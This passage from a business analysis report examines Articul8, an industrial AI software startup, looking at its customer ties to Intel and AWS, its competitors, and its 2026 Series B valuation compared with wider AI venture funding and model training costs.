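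If the June partnership succeeds, Articul8 will depend heavily on one company. For example, if the partner paid $10 million a year and all other customers together paid $30 million, a quarter of Articul8's recurring revenue would come from a single contract. The partner could use this to demand a lower price at renewal, though it would have to pay to redesign its products if it left.

### Customers who are also shareholders or suppliers

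SiliconANGLE named two of the 29 customers, Intel and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and both have other ties to Articul8. The June partner does too, since it bought shares in the Series B.

Intel owns part of Articul8 and supplied its original technology. I-Connect007's *Intel, DigitalBridge Launch Articul8, an Enterprise Generative AI Company* quotes a prediction from the launch that Articul8 would "deliver tangible business outcomes for Intel". Intel therefore had reasons to become a customer that an unrelated company would not have. An early order from a famous manufacturer makes a young company more credible, which benefits its shareholders. Intel's engineers also knew the software and its developers, so Articul8 did not have to win them over as it would engineers at another chipmaker.

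But the sale may still be sound. Subramaniyan told Chowdhry that even a brief equipment stoppage in a chip factory can cost millions, so Intel has good reason to drop a tool that doesn't work. He said that Intel's assistant searches decades of machine logs, sensor data and internal wikis to find the cause of a fault, then writes the work order for the repair. He credited it with saving thousands of engineering hours and significantly reducing downtime. The hours alone would not justify a large contract. At $100 an hour, 5,000 hours are worth $500,000, about half what the average Articul8 customer would pay in a year under a three-year contract. Most of the benefit must come from the reduced downtime, for which he gave no number.

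AWS is Articul8's supplier and sales partner as well as its customer. Articul8 developed its Llama-based models with AWS (AWS, *Articul8 AI detects equipment failures with 88% accuracy using Llama models*, 2026) and trains them on Amazon's cloud. The two companies signed a collaboration agreement in October 2024 to help customers deploy AI applications on AWS, according to Articul8 (2024). AWS earns money when those customers rent computing power to run Articul8's software. It is unclear which Articul8 products AWS itself uses, or for what.

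When a company buys from its own customer, its sales can look better than they are. If Articul8 pays AWS $5 million a year for computing and AWS pays Articul8 $5 million a year for software, Articul8's sales rise by $5 million even though the payments cancel out. There is nothing wrong with this if each payment is a fair price for something the buyer needs, but each company may also have been more willing to buy because the other was buying. US accounting rules sometimes require a company to subtract payments to a customer from its revenue, but no such rule applies to TCV or ARR.

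The June partner might be buying software partly to increase the value of its own shares in Articul8, but this is unlikely to be its main motive. At 8.8 times sales, another $10 million a year in sales would add about $88 million to Articul8's value. If the partner owns 6 per cent, its stake would gain about $5 million, on paper and only once, while it spent $10 million every year. The partner must expect the software to be useful, because otherwise it would lose money on the deal.

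The two sides may have negotiated the share price and the contract together, in which case neither number would be a reliable measure of what an unrelated party would pay.

How much these ties matter depends on how much of the $100 million comes from Intel, AWS and other connected companies. A tenth would hardly affect the case for the valuation, but half would mean Articul8 has shown much less demand from the open market than the full $100 million. A company listed in the United States must disclose when a single customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, but Articul8 is private and has not published a breakdown. Investors in the Series B may well have seen one.

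### What named customers say they use

The asset manager Franklin Templeton has given the clearest public account of any customer without a known stake in Articul8. In October 2024 it was using the platform on AWS to build AI applications and workflows that handle several types of data. Vasundhara Chetluru, its head of AI platform, said the firm's design philosophy "aligns well" with Articul8's. Her statement appeared in an Articul8 press release. The release described work in progress, so it does not show that the applications reached everyday use.

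Franklin Templeton has since turned to other suppliers for similar work. It announced a multi-year partnership with Wand AI, whose software manages teams of AI agents, after a year in which trials grew into working systems in several departments. Chetluru said this partnership had taken AI agents "out of the lab and into live production". In January 2026, Franklin Templeton (2026) also expanded its work with Microsoft through a new AI platform for the staff who sell its funds. A firm of that size can easily use three suppliers, and Lightscape Partners still listed it among Articul8's users that month. But Chetluru praised Wand AI in much more specific terms than she had praised Articul8, and it is unclear how much Franklin Templeton now spends on Articul8's platform.

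Hitachi Energy, a grid equipment maker and reported customer, does not seem to have said publicly what it uses from Articul8, but it has described its work with Microsoft in detail. Its *Hitachi reinvents Ellipse Enterprise Asset Management (EAM) solution with Microsoft's AI-enabled technology* explains how the company is rebuilding Ellipse, its 40-year-old software for managing equipment, on four Microsoft products. Hitachi Energy may use Articul8 for a smaller internal task. If so, Articul8 has a well-known customer but missed what was probably the larger contract.

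Townsend's *Articul8 AI Platform* (2026), which relies mostly on material from the company and its investors, describes additional customers. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), for which Intel originally adapted the software, reportedly completed 39 per cent more work and improved the relevance of its search results by 27 per cent. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks BCG measured and over what period. As far as is known, BCG is not a shareholder, but it was Intel's customer before Articul8 existed, so Articul8 did not have to find it.

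Townsend also lists an unnamed chip company in Santa Clara that uses the software to speed up product releases. In January, Articul8 (2026) listed the benefits of such work as accurate product descriptions, comparisons with competitors and messages for sales staff. This is useful marketing work, but general-purpose models do it well, and it is very different from diagnosing a failed machine. The customer is probably not Intel, which Townsend lists separately, but it could be NVIDIA, another Articul8 partner based in Santa Clara, so it is impossible to tell whether the customer already had ties to Articul8.

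Lightscape lists the consultancy Accenture and the Japanese IT services firm Itochu Techno-Solutions among the companies that trust Articul8. Adara Ventures, however, described Accenture as endorsing Articul8, which doesn't mean Accenture buys from it. Itochu Techno-Solutions supplies technology to other businesses, so it may be a reseller as much as a user. In April 2026 it also agreed to resell an alternative, Anthropic's Claude, according to PR Times' *Signed Reseller Agreement for US Anthropic's Generative AI 'Claude'* (2026).

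Public sources show that several large organisations have used the platform, but customers have said very little publicly about what they pay or whether they have renewed. Companies often keep their suppliers private, particularly in banking and energy, so this is only mild evidence against Articul8. Renewals would be the best evidence in its favour, and the company's oldest contracts should now be due for renewal.

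### Did Articul8 beat Palantir?

The June partner's comparison of suppliers may be the best evidence that Articul8 can win against larger competitors. A software maker that will sell the product under its own name has a lot to lose from a bad choice and can test the technology more thoroughly than most buyers.

Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms to governments and large companies, may have been among the rivals Articul8 beat. PulseAugur's *Articul8 secures $500M valuation and major industrial AI deal*, a summary of an article by Shane Snider in Data Center Knowledge, reports that Articul8 outperformed "rivals like Palantir and other foundation model providers". An AI model wrote the summary, and the phrase is slightly wrong because it implies that Palantir provides foundation models. Palantir is known for software that organises data and connects it to other companies' models. Snider's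 headline, "Articul8 Lands Major Industrial AI Deal, Beats Big GenAI Rivals", supports the general claim but does not name Palantir. The partner could confirm whether Palantir was one of the rivals, but it is anonymous.

The partner also had reasons to choose Articul8 that were unrelated to accuracy. It could buy several per cent of Articul8 for a sum that would have bought a negligible share of Palantir or Microsoft. A small supplier is more likely to change its plans to suit one customer. A maker of industrial software might also not want to build its products on technology from a company that could later sell directly to its customers.

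It is also unclear how independent the comparison was. Articul8 said that its results in entity extraction and diagram reading, which appear to come from its own tests, "were among the factors" behind the decision. The results are strong evidence for the product if the partner repeated the tests on its own documents, but they add nothing to what the company had already claimed if the partner accepted Articul8's scores.

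### Who else could win these customers?

Microsoft is probably a more serious competitor than Palantir, because many industrial companies already use its products. Hitachi Energy's rebuilt Ellipse combines maintenance records with finance and staffing data from Microsoft's business software, and can use all three to recommend when to service a machine. A utility that buys Ellipse gets AI as part of a system it needed anyway. To win the same customer, Articul8 has to show that its software is enough of an improvement to justify another contract, security review and supplier to manage.

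Amazon and Google are in a similar position. Both sell Articul8's products in their online marketplaces, which makes it easier for customers to buy them, and both offer their own tools for building AI agents. Whichever tools a customer picks, they earn money from the computing, so they have no strong reason to push Articul8 out or to favour it.

C3 AI, founded in 2009, has pursued a similar strategy to Articul8's for much longer. It sells a data platform with ready-made applications for equipment performance and supply chains. LNS Research's *Where Palantir Won & C3 Didn't* notes that C3 and Palantir look remarkably similar on paper but concludes that only Palantir succeeded in industry. Valuing Articul8 by its list of features is therefore risky, because two companies can offer much the same platform and applications to the same industries and end up with very different sales.

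As Townsend points out, Articul8's knowledge graph and trained models are hard to replace, so customers who start to rely on them should be slow to leave. This makes each dollar of recurring revenue more valuable to investors. It may also make new customers harder to win, because a careful buyer will notice before signing that leaving would be difficult.

Industrial software makers could be Articul8's best sales channel or its strongest competitors. They already hold the maintenance records and drawings that its models need, and their customers trust them. iBase-t and the June partner chose to work with Articul8. Hitachi Energy built its new software with Microsoft and sells its own AI products for ageing grid equipment, as EEPower's *Hitachi Energy Launches AI-Powered Suite for Infrastructure* reports. If most of the others do the same, Articul8 will have to sell to factories and utilities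 one at a time, which is slow and expensive. A few more partnerships worth $10 million a year each would do more to justify the valuation than dozens of average customers signed directly.

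## How large is this round beside other AI funding in 2026?

Articul8's round was tiny compared with the largest AI deals of 2026 but larger than a typical Series B. If the company raised the planned $70 million, its round was about one and a half times the size of the median Series B for an American AI start-up, at nearly twice the median valuation.

### Where the money went

American start-ups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA (2026), the trade association for US venture capital firms. That was already about 44 per cent above the previous full-year record, set in 2021. AI companies received 82.7 per cent of the money. Articul8's $70 million would be about one dollar in every 7,400 raised by all start-ups.

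Five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter alone, or 38 per cent of the record nine-month total, according to PitchBook (2026), which supplies NVCA's figures. OpenAI raised $122 billion of that, about 1,700 times what Articul8 planned to raise.

AI's share is smaller worldwide. In the third quarter, AI start-ups raised $102 billion of the $159 billion in venture funding, or 64 per cent, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Databricks and Safe Superintelligence raised the most, $5 billion each. The American and worldwide percentages cover different periods, and the American one includes OpenAI's very large round.

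Articul8 completed its round while venture money was unusually plentiful. KPMG (2026) counted $227.4 billion of venture investment worldwide in the second quarter, the second-highest quarterly total on record. The third-quarter total was about 25 per cent lower, at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Crunchbase's data show a fall of the same size.

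Giant deals dominate these totals, so it is more useful to compare Articul8's round with smaller ones. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5 per cent of US venture dollars in the first half, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026). NVCA's figures imply a first-half total of about $417 billion, which leaves roughly $52 billion for smaller rounds. Articul8's share of that would be about one dollar in 750, which is substantial for one company.

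Excluding the ten largest, the deals KPMG counted in the second quarter averaged about $14.5 million. Many were seed rounds, so a Series B should be well above that average, but $70 million is nearly five times as much.

### Beside a typical Series B

PitchBook publishes medians for each stage, and a few huge deals barely affect them. *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a median pre-money valuation of $203 million for a US Series B in the first quarter. The median was $270.8 million for AI companies and $174 million for non-AI companies.

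Carta, which sells software for tracking who owns a company's shares, reports lower figures for its own customers. In *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026), the median software company raised $25 million in its Series B at a valuation of $191 million. Walker estimated that at least half the companies in the data were AI businesses.

The table compares Articul8's round with these medians and with three much larger deals. The figures for Modal Labs, which provides computing infrastructure for AI developers, come from *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026).

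| Round | Date | Raised | Valuation | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First quarter 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | General-purpose models |
| Anthropic, Series G | First quarter 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | General-purpose models |
| Modal Labs, Series D | October 2026 | $750 million | $15.75 billion, post-money | AI infrastructure |
| Median US AI Series C | First quarter 2026 | $82 million | $606.5 million, pre-money | Various |
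| Articul8, Series B | January to June 2026 | $70 million planned | $500 million, pre-money | AI software for industry |
| Median US AI Series B | First quarter 2026 | $45 million | $270.8 million, pre-money | Various |
| Median Series B on Carta | First half of 2026 | $25 million | $191 million | Software |

Articul8's Series B looks more like a small Series C. Both the planned amount and the valuation are about two-thirds of the way from the median AI Series B to the median AI Series C. If the round raised only $50 million, the amount would be close to the Series B median, and the valuation would look more unusual.

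Articul8's valuation may partly follow from the amount it raised. Walker points out that a valuation often results from how much cash a company raises and what share it sells. The median Series B company on Carta sold 12 per cent. Selling 12 per cent for $70 million gives a post-money valuation of $583 million and a pre-money valuation of $513 million, very close to Articul8's. The median AI company in PitchBook's data sold 15.9 per cent at this stage, which would have put Articul8's pre-money valuation at about $370 million. Articul8 therefore got fairly ordinary terms by Carta's measure and good ones by PitchBook's, but raising $70 million was less ordinary.

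The timing also affects how high the price looks. Articul8 announced the first tranche on 7 January, so it must have negotiated the price mostly in 2025, when the median AI Series B valuation was $190.8 million. The first investors bought in at about 2.6 times that median. By the first quarter of 2026, the median had risen by 42 per cent, so if the software company that invested last paid the same share price, it paid a smaller premium over the market. It could also see five more months of Articul8's results before it signed.

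Articul8's valuation rose faster than those of most AI companies. In early 2026 the median AI company was valued at 2.2 times its valuation in the previous round, while Articul8 claimed a five-fold increase. Articul8's rounds were also further apart, at about two years, compared with PitchBook medians of 1.2 to 1.6 years. A typical AI company that took 1.6 years to reach 2.2 times its old valuation would reach about 2.7 times in two years at the same annual growth rate. Even a four-fold rise for Articul8 would be well above that.

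Medians for AI companies also mix very different businesses. According to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), a start-up developing its own foundation models, the large models on which other products run, might be valued at $300 million at Series A, compared with $55 million for a company outside AI. Articul8 mostly adapts other companies' models. The median for businesses of that kind would probably be lower than $270.8 million, so Articul8's valuation would stand out more.

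Still, a $500 million valuation is no longer rare. NVCA counted 992 active unicorns in the United States at the end of September, each valued at least twice as high as Articul8.

### How do other companies' prices compare with their sales?

Articul8's $500 million valuation was 8.8 times its $57 million sales forecast for 2026, a higher ratio than the average for listed software companies early that year. Stanford and colleagues report that the average ratio of share value to expected sales for listed software fell from about 7 to 5.5 in the first quarter. Those ratios would value Articul8 at about $400 million and $314 million, respectively.

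Private AI companies such as Salient can have much higher ratios. Modal Labs had recently passed $1 billion in annualised revenue when it raised money at a $15.75 billion valuation, a ratio of just under 16. That is close to Articul8's 16.7, which is based on a rough estimate of its recurring revenue in January 2026. But Modal had over 30 times the revenue, and large companies find it harder to keep growing quickly.

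Investors value young companies on expected sales because current sales are a poor predictor of what the business will be worth when they sell their shares. Suppose a start-up has $10 million in sales and will double them every year for three years, to $80 million. If a buyer then pays 5.5 times sales, or $440 million, an investor who wants a return of 30 per cent a year can pay $200 million today (440/1.3³), which is 20 times current sales. If sales grow by only 10 per cent a year, the same calculation gives $33 million, or 3.3 times current sales.

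The method is very sensitive to the forecast. If the first company doubles its sales for two years and then stops growing, it is worth $100 million today, half the earlier figure. A company's own forecast, such as Articul8's $57 million, therefore strongly affects the price.

By the same reasoning, for the Series B investors to triple their money by the end of 2031, Articul8 would have to grow from its post-money valuation of $570 million to about $1.7 billion. At 5.5 times sales, that would require about $311 million in annual sales. If Articul8 reaches $57 million by the end of 2026, it must then grow by about 40 per cent a year for five years, and somewhat faster if it issues more shares. That growth rate is ambitious but not outlandish for a software company of its size.

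Stanford and colleagues attribute the fall in software stocks to the launch of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that made investors doubt whether businesses would keep paying for their existing software subscriptions. Articul8 could benefit if customers move their budgets from older software to AI, but it could also suffer, because a general-purpose product that replaces other specialised software might replace some of Articul8's too. Its last investor agreed to the $500 million valuation months after the fall, so that investor evidently expected the benefit to outweigh the harm, or thought the partnership was worth the price anyway.

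Valuations set during a boom can also fall later. The Next Web reports that on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, businesses that last raised money in 2021 trade at a median discount of 59.1 per cent to that round's price, while those that last raised in 2026 trade at no discount. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the strongest companies of 2021 have mostly raised money again and so dropped out of the older group. But Brex, a financial technology company valued at $12.3 billion at its pandemic peak, sold to Capital One for $5.2 billion. If AI valuations fall in the same way, Articul8 could meet its sales targets and still have to accept a lower price in its next round.

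### What can $70 million pay for?

If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, $70 million would employ about 78 people for three years without any income from customers. Articul8 has customer income, so the money could support a larger team or last longer. A large part of it is likely to go to sales staff, since Articul8 put "go-to-market expansion" first among its plans in June.

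The computing for specialised training is cheap. Meta reported that it pretrained Llama 4 Maverick, the model Articul8 adapts, on about 22 trillion tokens, using 2.38 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At that rate, further training on 100 billion tokens, a very large technical library, would take about 11,000 chip-hours and cost about $22,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning and less efficient equipment would raise the cost, and developers usually need many trial runs, but even a hundred runs of this size would cost only about $2 million. Articul8 probably spends far more on the engineers and industry experts who prepare the material and check the results.

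By the same arithmetic, the chip time for Maverick's own pretraining would cost less than $5 million, but that leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and Llama 4 Behemoth, the much larger model that Meta used to help train Maverick. Articul8's $70 million might be enough to build a modest general-purpose model from scratch, but the company would gain little by spending its money on a model that it can already download.

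Training a leading model costs far more than Articul8 plans to raise. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. At that growth rate, if the cost reached $1 billion at the start of 2027, it would have been about $400 million a year earlier, nearly six times the planned round. This is a projection from older models, so the true figure could be quite different, but the round would cover it only if it were about a sixth as large. The estimate also spreads the price of the chips over their useful life, and a company that had to buy them outright would need much more cash at the start.

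Model developers also raise large sums. Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion is about 70 times Articul8's planned round. Such companies also spend money on staff, research and data centres, so their funding doesn't measure the cost of one model, but it does show how much capital investors think they need to compete. Articul8 can stay out of that competition as long as Meta or another developer keeps releasing strong models that anyone can adapt.
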